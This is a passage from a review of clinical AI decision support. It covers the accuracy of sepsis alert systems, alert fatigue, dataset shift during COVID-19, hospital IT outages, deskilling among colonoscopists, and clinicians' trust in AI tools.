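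The same weakness affects claims that TREWS saves lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly classifies the study that found lower mortality as a cohort study, although Mirugwe (2026) calls it a prospective trial in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The researchers observed which patients received a prompt response and did not assign it. Those patients may have survived more often partly because they were on better-staffed wards or had a more recognizable illness.

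Assigning alerts at random avoids this problem, because the comparison no longer depends on which doctors choose to answer them. The same review describes a trial at a single hospital in Thailand that randomized groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. The gain is smaller than the TREWS figures might suggest, but it is much better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any effect on care or patients, while the rest tested how well a model could predict sepsis.

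*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments with sepsis alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Admission to intensive care did not clearly change. The lower risk of death is encouraging, but alerts can also reduce the death rate among sepsis patients without preventing any deaths, if they lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases and so spread the same number of deaths over more patients.

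### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers outside the company published a critical evaluation in 2021. According to figures cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model, at its standard settings, identified 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its warnings were correct.

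One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctors' own suspicion. Mirugwe describes a later test in which the model's reported accuracy of 87% fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, when a warning is most useful.

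Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the warning threshold in each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

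| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that triggered a warning | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores for each one followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The updated model outperformed the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. It still missed four in ten sepsis cases at these thresholds. Positive predictive value is usually lower when a condition is rarer, but Michigan had a lower value than MetroHealth despite having more sepsis, because the model gave many more false warnings there. A hospital therefore can't calculate its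 own false-alarm rate from another hospital's results and its own sepsis rate.

The last row of the table counts scores rather than patients. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so this count is closer to what staff would experience if every high score produced a warning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two counts in 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. They used the second version of the model, without local adjustment, while nobody could see its output. When they counted by patient, 14.5% of warnings were correct, or about six false warnings for every true one. When they counted by score, about 4% were correct, or 24 false warnings for every true one.

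Both figures are correct. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high all day counts as one false warning under the first method and many under the second. A hospital that chooses software by the first figure may therefore get more complaints from nurses than it expected.

Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 and fewer than one in a hundred of those under 34.

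Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts for a time to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting all alerts for eight hours after each one, the model became worse at distinguishing patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then silences a later correct one. Muting can still spare staff many interruptions, but hospitals have to weigh that against missing more patients. They might ease this tradeoff by muting an alert only after someone has examined the patient, and lifting the mute if the patient's condition changes.

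### What made staff respond

TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases, and about 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the researchers' later review of the records. Henry and colleagues contrast its performance with that of a widely used system, the first Epic model, whose alerts were right 2.4% of the time. That exaggerates the gap, because the 2.4% is based on alerts close to the onset of sepsis, whereas the TREWS figures are based on patients. Per patient, the first Epic model's figure was 12%, and the second version's is between 13% and 26%, though at a lower sensitivity than TREWS. The studies also defined sepsis differently, so they can't establish which current system is more accurate.

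Accuracy probably still contributed to the high response rate. Doctors have more reason to respond to an alert when one in four flagged patients is ill than when one in eight is, and the lower response rate after days with many alerts fits this explanation. Workflow may also have mattered. Henry and colleagues point out that emergency staff have the record open more often than ward staff, so they are more likely to see an icon in it. The rule-based alert that TREWS replaced at one hospital used pop-ups instead of an icon.

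Mirugwe credits clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS, but concedes that TREWS and Epic's model differ in several other ways. He adds that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. His source for this figure compares general early warning scores, so the figure should be treated with caution. Neither Wong and colleagues' main results nor Tuttle and colleagues' silent test measures how staff respond to the second version. A hospital could separate the causes by randomly assigning wards to receive the same model's warnings as either pop-ups or icons.

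Some hospitals let software call the rapid response team directly, without waiting for a clinician to decide. In the study of such a system by Nahass and colleagues that Cheng summarizes, the team went out more often and fewer inpatients died. This design keeps staff from ignoring alerts, but it also keeps clinicians from stopping false ones. If the alerts caused the drop in deaths, the extra visits by skilled staff could have contributed as much as the accuracy of the predictions.

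### Triage nurses and bed managers

Triage tools are harder to ignore, because nurses have to assign every patient a triage level and the recommendation appears as they do so. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of one such tool. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

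Better results are not enough to tell how nurses used the advice. Suppose 100 patients need critical care. The nurses alone would recognize 70 of them, and the tool alone would recognize 80. Both would recognize 60 of the same patients, only the tool would recognize another 20, only the nurses another 10, and both would miss the remaining 10. With the tool, the nurses recognize 78. The table shows two ways they could reach that number.

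| | Nurses who mostly defer | Nurses who choose carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool when only it is right | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Follow the tool when only they are right | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Patients recognized | 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 | 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 |

The first group follows the tool in 80% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, while the second follows it in 40% and is much better at telling when it is wrong. If an update made the tool less accurate, the first group's patients would suffer more. An evaluation could distinguish the groups by recording the level each nurse had in mind before she saw the recommendation, although asking for it would take up some of her few minutes with the patient.

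Shorter emergency department stays also need careful interpretation. A triage tool that moves patients out of the crowded middle level can shorten the average visit even if some of the patients it moves to a less urgent level should have stayed where they were.

A forecast's accuracy after the fact is a poor guide to whether hospital administrators relied on it well, because their response can change the outcome. Some hospitals bring their bed managers together in a command center, a control room with live displays of occupied beds, waiting patients and expected arrivals. If the software forecasts a shortage and the managers prevent it by opening another ward, the forecast looks wrong. When a forecast shortage does happen, it may be because nobody acted on the forecast.

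Waiting times and deaths vary with the season, so an evaluation could instead compare them with those at a similar hospital over the same months. It would still measure the effect of the whole room, including the daily meetings and staff now sitting together, not just the software.

### Mistakes in discharge papers

Yesil reports a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department that let researchers compare what the software wrote with what the doctors signed, which is a rarer kind of evidence. The researchers assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers that doctors either assembled from standard templates or reviewed after a language model had drafted them. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

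Families understood the two kinds of papers about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). Reviewers found no discrepancies they considered seriously consequential in the 117 final records that doctors use. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, such discrepancies could have gone undetected even if they occur in about one in twenty.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the child's record (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

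The effort of checking plausibly explains the difference. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a sentence about a symptom the child didn't have, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like a normal medical term. For example, a draft might expand "OM" to osteomyelitis, a bone infection, when it stood for otitis media, an ear infection. That mistake would be obvious in a child with earache, but many abbreviations have meanings that are more alike, and the doctor would have to go back to the original note to catch those errors. Drafting software could make the check easier by leaving the abbreviation beside its expansion.

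Doctors edited 83% of the drafts, but that figure does not by itself show that they reviewed them carefully. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the original drafts with the final records to see what reviewers missed as well as what they changed.

Review can also remove useful material. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency doctors at a South Korean hospital write discharge notes for 50 patient cases, with and without a model's draft. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the notes doctors edited from drafts scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes they wrote themselves and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The doctors may have cut details that didn't matter, so the edited notes weren't necessarily worse than the drafts.

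### What override rates leave out

Hospitals can easily count how often staff dismiss a system's advice, and they often treat a high rate as a sign of failure. Doctors who answered TREWS alerts dismissed 62% of them. The following table compares their answers with the researchers' later review of the records. Figures are approximate where Henry and colleagues give only percentages.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
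|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Doctor dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

By this standard, about 88% of the dismissals were right, while nearly half of the confirmations were wrong. Doctors dismissed 29% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and 75% of the alerts for patients without it, so they distinguished the two groups to a useful degree. If they had dismissed the same share of alerts (62%) at random, they would have rejected about 4,700 correct warnings instead of 2,200.

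The review of the records is also an imperfect standard, because it identified sepsis partly from orders that showed a doctor suspected an infection. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and ordered no tests, there could be too little evidence for the patient to count as a sepsis case, and the dismissal would look correct. Confirming an alert could prompt the orders that later made the patient meet the definition. Some dismissals were also right at the time, because the doctor was asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment and the infection worsened afterward.

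Override rates from different hospitals may not measure the same behavior. One hospital might count an alert as overridden when a doctor clicks "dismiss", and another when she orders no treatment. A doctor can also acknowledge an alert just to clear it from the screen, or treat the patient without responding to the alert. If a system repeats its warnings, one sensible decision can be counted as ten overrides.

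To find out whether staff rely on a system appropriately, a hospital would have to review samples of both the advice they followed and the advice they rejected, ideally with reviewers who don't know which was which. It would also need to review a sample of patients for whom the system gave no warning. TREWS never flagged 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, and its override rate doesn't include them.

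## Records from pandemic surges and computer outages

Clinicians learn how far to rely on a system by seeing how it performs on the patients they usually treat. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks. In a computer outage, by contrast, the patients stay much the same but clinicians lose access to the software.

### Sepsis warnings in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the warnings that the original Epic Sepsis Model produced in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and included at most one warning per patient per day.

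| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Warnings per day | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell 35% while warnings rose 43%. A nurse with five patients would have gone from about one flagged patient every two days to one a day.

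The share of patients flagged rose partly because hospitals canceled planned operations, which kept healthier people away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered a warning, the original 953 warnings a day would have covered 14% of those who remained, and the additional 410 raised the share to 21%. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the additional warnings were correct. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so the model may have stayed as accurate as before while producing more work than the staff could handle.

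### How a new disease makes a model out of date

A model can also become less accurate when patients no longer resemble those in the data its developers used. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call this mismatch dataset shift in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

A sepsis model learns from old records how often patients with certain signs had sepsis. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 have a fever and fast breathing, and 30 of those have bacterial sepsis. The model estimates a 30% risk for anyone with these signs and triggers a warning. Then planned operations stop, and 350 healthier patients stay away. Of the remaining beds, 60 go to people with COVID-19, who have the same two signs but no bacterial infection.

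| | Before | Healthier patients stay away | COVID-19 patients arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |
| Patients with a warning | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Patients with a warning and bacterial sepsis | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of patients flagged | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% | 19% |

When a hospital has fewer healthier patients, the model flags a larger share of those who remain, but its warnings are no less reliable. The new disease makes them less reliable because it is another common cause of fever and fast breathing. The model still gives each patient with these symptoms a 30% risk, since the same inputs always produce the same score.

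Whether the additional warnings are false also depends on whether sepsis caused by a virus counts. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the coronavirus in 28.2% of COVID-19 hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals. If the same share of the 60 new patients in the example had it, 47 of the 160 warnings would be correct, or 29%, almost the same as before. But antibiotics, the usual response to a sepsis warning, don't treat viruses, so a correct warning could still lead to the wrong treatment.

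Changes in what staff do can also make a model's predictions less accurate. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter cites a study in which the timing of a laboratory test often predicted a patient's outcome better than the test's result, because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone with a new disease, risk scores may rise even though no patient is sicker.

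A nurse in the invented hospital who had learned that nearly one in three warnings was right should now expect about one in five, but her screen looks the same. Because trust lags behind performance, she may rely too heavily on the warnings at first, then learn to ignore them and keep ignoring them after the surge.

### How Michigan switched off its warnings

Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts. They reported the problem, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong and colleagues. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, and Finlayson and colleagues credit the committee with recognizing that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

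Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, whereas Wong and colleagues report only that the number of alerts rose. Karandeep Singh of Michigan helped write both accounts, so they are not independent. Suchi Saria, who has a financial stake in the competing TREWS system, also signed the Finlayson letter. Neither publication gives the share of Michigan's alerts that were wrong, so the shutdown is good evidence that the alerts burdened nurses but weaker evidence that they became less accurate.

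Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to look for disagreement between a model's predictions and their own judgment. They want hospitals to make such concerns easy to report and to tell staff what happened to their reports. Michigan's nurses were well placed to notice such disagreement because they often knew that a patient had COVID-19, which a model from 2018 could not take into account.

This kind of detection works much better for false alarms than for missed cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimated how a sepsis model built on intensive-care data from 2008 to 2010 performed on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, there were seven more false alarms and one more missed case. Nurses would probably notice the extra false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert. If a new disease had instead made the Michigan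 model miss more patients, there would have been fewer alerts on the wards, and the nurses might have had nothing to report.

Pausing the alerts may also have harmed patients with bacterial sepsis, who lost whatever protection the model gave them. That protection may have been small, because the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at its standard settings.

### The Deterioration Index

While Michigan was switching off one Epic model, many hospitals were turning to another, the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a score for the risk of getting worse. KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’* summarizes an April 24, 2020 report by the news site Stat, which found that dozens of hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill. Many of these hospitals were still struggling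 to find out whether it worked for the new disease. Normally a hospital would first test such a tool on hundreds of its own patients.

Administrators had some reason to trust the index. More than 50 health systems already used it, so they could extend it instead of installing a new tool. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor who said the model was "helping save lives". In another announcement, Epic cited a study from six health systems and reported that 21 organizations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients.

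These reasons were not equally strong. The doctor could not know which of his patients would have survived without the index. The number of users showed that other administrators had made the same choice, perhaps for the same reasons. The study was better evidence, though it came from Epic, which sold the index. Epic's most useful offering may have been a software update that let hospitals measure the index's performance on their own COVID-19 patients.

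Stanford Health Care was among the hospitals that held off on using AI to manage COVID-19 patients, according to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus tests the value of artificial intelligence in medicine*. The expected surge had not reached the San Francisco Bay Area, so Stanford had too few patients for a test. Hospitals in the middle of a surge had plenty of patients to test the index on but little time.

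An independent test, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), covered 392 COVID-19 hospital stays at one academic medical center between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index gave a patient who deteriorated a higher score than one who didn't 79% of the time. At a high-risk threshold, it flagged about 55 patients, of whom about 40 deteriorated, typically a day later. It missed the other 63 patients who deteriorated. Among patients whose scores stayed very low for their first 48 hours, one in ten deteriorated later, which matters if a hospital uses low scores to decide whom to send home.

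The index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests on more than half a million hospital stays and also found 79%. A new disease may affect this kind of prediction less because the index estimates whether a patient will get worse from any cause. Low oxygen is dangerous whether a virus or a bacterium causes it, but a doctor cannot tell from a fever alone which of the two is responsible.

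The share of correct warnings, 74%, was high largely because so many of the patients were seriously ill. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, 20.6% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of other ward patients. If the index had the same sensitivity and specificity in the other ward patients, only about a quarter of its high-risk warnings would be correct. Staff who learned to trust it during the surge could therefore have trusted it too much on an ordinary ward a year later.

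Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) later reported less favorable results in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Among 13,737 patients, the index performed acceptably when they judged each score separately but poorly when they judged whole hospital stays. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. None of these tests measured whether patients did better because staff could see the score.

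### When the software disappears

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a hospital's electronic systems and demand payment to restore them. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied how these attacks affected patients insured by Medicare, the US public program that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version by McGlave and colleagues identified 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Attacked hospitals tend to be larger than others, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. The published analysis instead uses hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the control group, according to its supplemental appendix.

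According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. If 3% of such patients would normally die, about 4% would die during an attack. Because these patients had arrived before the attack, a change in who came to the hospital can't explain the increase.

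In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found that staff lost access to patient records, telephones, scans, laboratory results and fetal monitors, as well as decision support. Some of the harms suggest reliance on software. Intensive-care staff, for example, had often left dose calculations and the interpretation of trends to computers, and cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. When staff failed to record an allergy at admission, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later.

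On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals by checking whether their internet services responded. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as access to records, scans or fetal monitoring. Most of the services whose recovery they timed came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

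Tully and colleagues infer that some doctors lost automated ordering and decision support. A network scan can't confirm this because a hospital may have had a backup that worked inside the building. The study also did not measure harm to patients. Outages after cyberattacks usually last much longer, averaging more than 24 days according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (2025).

There is less evidence on fallbacks than on losses. Sending patients elsewhere seems to work when another hospital is close by. McGlave and colleagues found that neighboring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, with no evidence of more deaths among the patients they admitted. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of one attack in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside the hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighboring hospitals. An average over all admissions could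 easily hide harm to such a small group. In rural areas, the nearest working hospital was four to seven times as far away as in cities.

Staff in the affected hospitals often improvised. Some wards gave patients bells and whistles in place of call buttons, and some doctors shared clinical information through Gmail and social media, which put privacy at risk. One cancer service agreed on explicit tiers of urgency to decide who would receive the limited chemotherapy available, which staff could apply on paper in place of a computer schedule.

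*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a fallback that worked in a planned outage. A hospital with 1,936 inpatients shut down its main system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. Staff looked up patient information in a separate program and used an emergency system to issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of just under 19 minutes to carry out. This shows that a prepared backup can work on a quiet night when staff have advance notice. An unexpected outage in a busy emergency department would place much greater demands on the backup, which may not provide automated warnings even if it restores access to patient records.

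### Performance without AI after using it

A fallback also depends on whether staff can still do the work unaided. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

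The main objection is that the patients may have differed. Once a center has AI, the patients examined without it have been selected in some way, and the season changes too. In Norwegian data from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found sizable polyps in 56% of patients who came for follow-up of earlier growths, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, replacing 15 of every 100 patients from the follow-up group with patients who have bowel disease would lower detection by 6 points with no loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded and still found a decline (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so a shift in patients could explain that decline only if it involved something they didn't record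 or measured poorly.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the adjusted analysis, neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible.

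The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, whom the AI did not help, may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Among the less experienced, almost a year and a half of additional practice could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

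Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. This study has the same weakness, since doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but a temporary loss would be enough to cause trouble in a sudden outage, when doctors have no time to readjust.

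### Surge, software or reliance

During a crisis, patients can suffer because there are too many of them for the staff, because the software is wrong, or because staff have come to depend on it. The pandemic records mostly don't separate these causes. Wong and colleagues' counts distinguish the effect of fewer patients from that of more warnings, but include no deaths or delays in treatment. The tests of the Deterioration Index show which patients it missed, but not whether a low score reassured a doctor who would otherwise have acted.

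Ransomware studies rule out a surge as the main cause, because the attacked hospitals had fewer patients. But an outage alone doesn't show whether care got worse because staff lost the software's help or because relying on it had weakened their skill or vigilance. In an invented example, staff promptly recognize 60 of 100 sepsis patients before their hospital installs a warning system, 75 with the system, and 55 when it fails. The outage reduces prompt recognition by 20 patients, and losing the system's benefit accounts for 15 of them. Only the remaining 5 could reflect weaker skill or vigilance, and in a ransomware attack missing laboratory results might explain those too. The Medicare analysis measures the whole decline and has no baseline from before hospitals had the software. The colonoscopy studies have that baseline, but they cover a single task and don't involve a computer failure.

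Michigan's pause came closer to removing one system while leaving the others running. Researchers could measure how much the speed of its bacterial sepsis treatment changed after the pause, and compare that with the change over the same weeks at hospitals that kept their warnings on. If treatment at Michigan became slower than before the hospital installed the model, and the other hospitals did not slow as much, reliance on the model would be a plausible cause.

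## Surveys and interviews with clinicians and administrators

Hospital records can show that nurses complained about too many alerts, but they seldom show why staff came to trust a system. Researchers have asked clinicians about this, including some who had never used AI at work and others who had used a particular system for months. National surveys of hospital leaders have instead mainly covered how they test the software and who is accountable for it.

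### Trust and the severity of illness

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. Thirty-nine worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. Twelve of the 57 were nurses. The clinicians rated how far they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

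| Patient | Would somewhat or strongly trust AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63% to 85% |
| Getting worse, on a ward | 47% | 35% to 60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32% to 57% |
| Not yet diagnosed, in the emergency department | 44% | 32% to 57% |

Respondents clearly trusted AI more for stable patients than for the other three kinds, whose figures are too close to tell apart. The same 57 people rated all four kinds of patient, so at least 18 of them would trust AI for a stable patient but not for a critically ill one.

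Clinicians may expect AI to be less accurate for very sick patients, or they may expect it to be just as accurate but its errors to do more harm. Either expectation makes checking the AI's output more worthwhile, but the two call for different responses from a hospital. Good test results from intensive care could reassure staff who doubt the AI's accuracy, but would not make its errors there any less dangerous.

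Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals could introduce AI for less severely ill patients first and extend it as staff gain confidence, though they have not tested this. Success with stable patients may be weak evidence of a system's accuracy for critically ill ones, so trust gained that way could be misplaced.

Interviews at Emory also complicate the pattern. Three doctors and two advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) considered a case of septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. They were skeptical about AI for the first fluids and antibiotics, perhaps because a protocol already covers these, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. Clinicians may find AI most useful for some of the patients for whom they trust it least, though five people are too few to settle this.

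The 75% is not a reliable estimate for clinicians in general. Darla and colleagues recruited volunteers through emails, flyers and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate, and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in their clinical work. The drop in trust for sicker patients is more convincing than any single percentage because it comes from comparing each person's own answers.

### The warnings clinicians say they want

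Darla and colleagues also showed three pairs of mock alerts to 11 clinicians, six of them nurses. They adapted the alerts from PRECISE, a trial in which software recommends a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections.

Ten of the 11 preferred an alert with buttons to accept or reject the new fluid over one that had already changed the order and let them cancel the change. Seven preferred a longer alert with reasons and a link to the research, and two others wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. An intensive-care doctor who does AI research said people were tired of the term, and a nurse thought seeing it on every recommendation could cause distrust.

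Not mentioning AI may make an alert more acceptable, but it conflicts with transparency, since clinicians and patients may reasonably expect to know where a recommendation came from. The findings about preferences are also tentative because the two alerts in each pair differed in several ways, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and several of the researchers work on the PRECISE trial.

Clinicians may also prefer less effective designs, a pattern Darla and colleagues call the preference-effectiveness paradox. An optional recommendation leaves the clinician in control, but busy staff may miss it or put off acting on it. If the software changes the order itself, more patients will probably receive the recommended fluid, including some for whom it is the wrong choice.

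All 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. In experiments, however, explanations have rarely helped clinicians reject wrong advice. People who have worked with a particular system often ask for other kinds of information.

### What clinicians cite once a system is in use

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS, the sepsis system, for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it only checked measurements against fixed limits. The clinicians did not think understanding how it assessed an individual patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore the display of important measurements.

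Staff had come to trust the system in other ways. They had watched how it behaved with different patients, and many used it because a colleague or department head had endorsed it. Some cited how it had been developed and tested, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the department's own. Staff also valued being able to question the developers, adjust the system's sensitivity and make the final decision themselves.

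One clinician wanted transparency about the motivation and priorities behind the tool, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool".

These clinicians may have been unusually favorable toward the system, because they had agreed to an interview and their hospital had involved staff closely in introducing it. Doctors also answered most of the system's alerts, so the interviews are more useful for understanding why this system succeeded than why others fail.

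Sepsis Watch, the Duke University Hospital system, gave no explanations. Rapid response nurses watched a screen that showed each emergency patient's risk on a colored card. When the risk was high, a nurse reviewed the patient's record and called the emergency doctor. Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. They too judged the system mainly by their own experience of it, and several doctors asked to hear about sepsis cases they had missed and the system had caught.

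However, each doctor's own experience is a small sample. Suppose one in four of a system's warnings is right, roughly the TREWS figure, and each of 20 doctors receives eight warnings. If the warnings are independent, about two of the doctors will see only false alarms (a 10% chance for each doctor), and about two others will find the system right at least half the time (an 11% chance). Feedback based on all the doctors' patients would show them more accurately how often the system is right.

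Lazzarino (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, studied simpler alerts at three English hospital trusts, through interviews with 13 nurses and 9 consultants (senior doctors) and observation at two of the trusts. Participants valued the reminders but insisted that the alerts could not replace a professional's knowledge. One emergency consultant, responsible for 60 patients at a time, could keep track of them only electronically but acknowledged that the system had flaws. This consultant seems to have relied on the system more because of the number of patients than because of confidence in its accuracy.

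Two of the trusts used the same record software, which staff at both found awkward. At one, staff complained of too many alerts, and the sepsis team worked only office hours. The other had reduced pop-ups, held weekly meetings about the alert with staff of all ranks, and had an outreach team on duty day and night. Its staff seemed to make better use of the alert, though Lazzarino did not observe work there. At the third trust, which used a different system and a quiet icon, staff acted on the alert readily, but some thought it led to unnecessary referrals.

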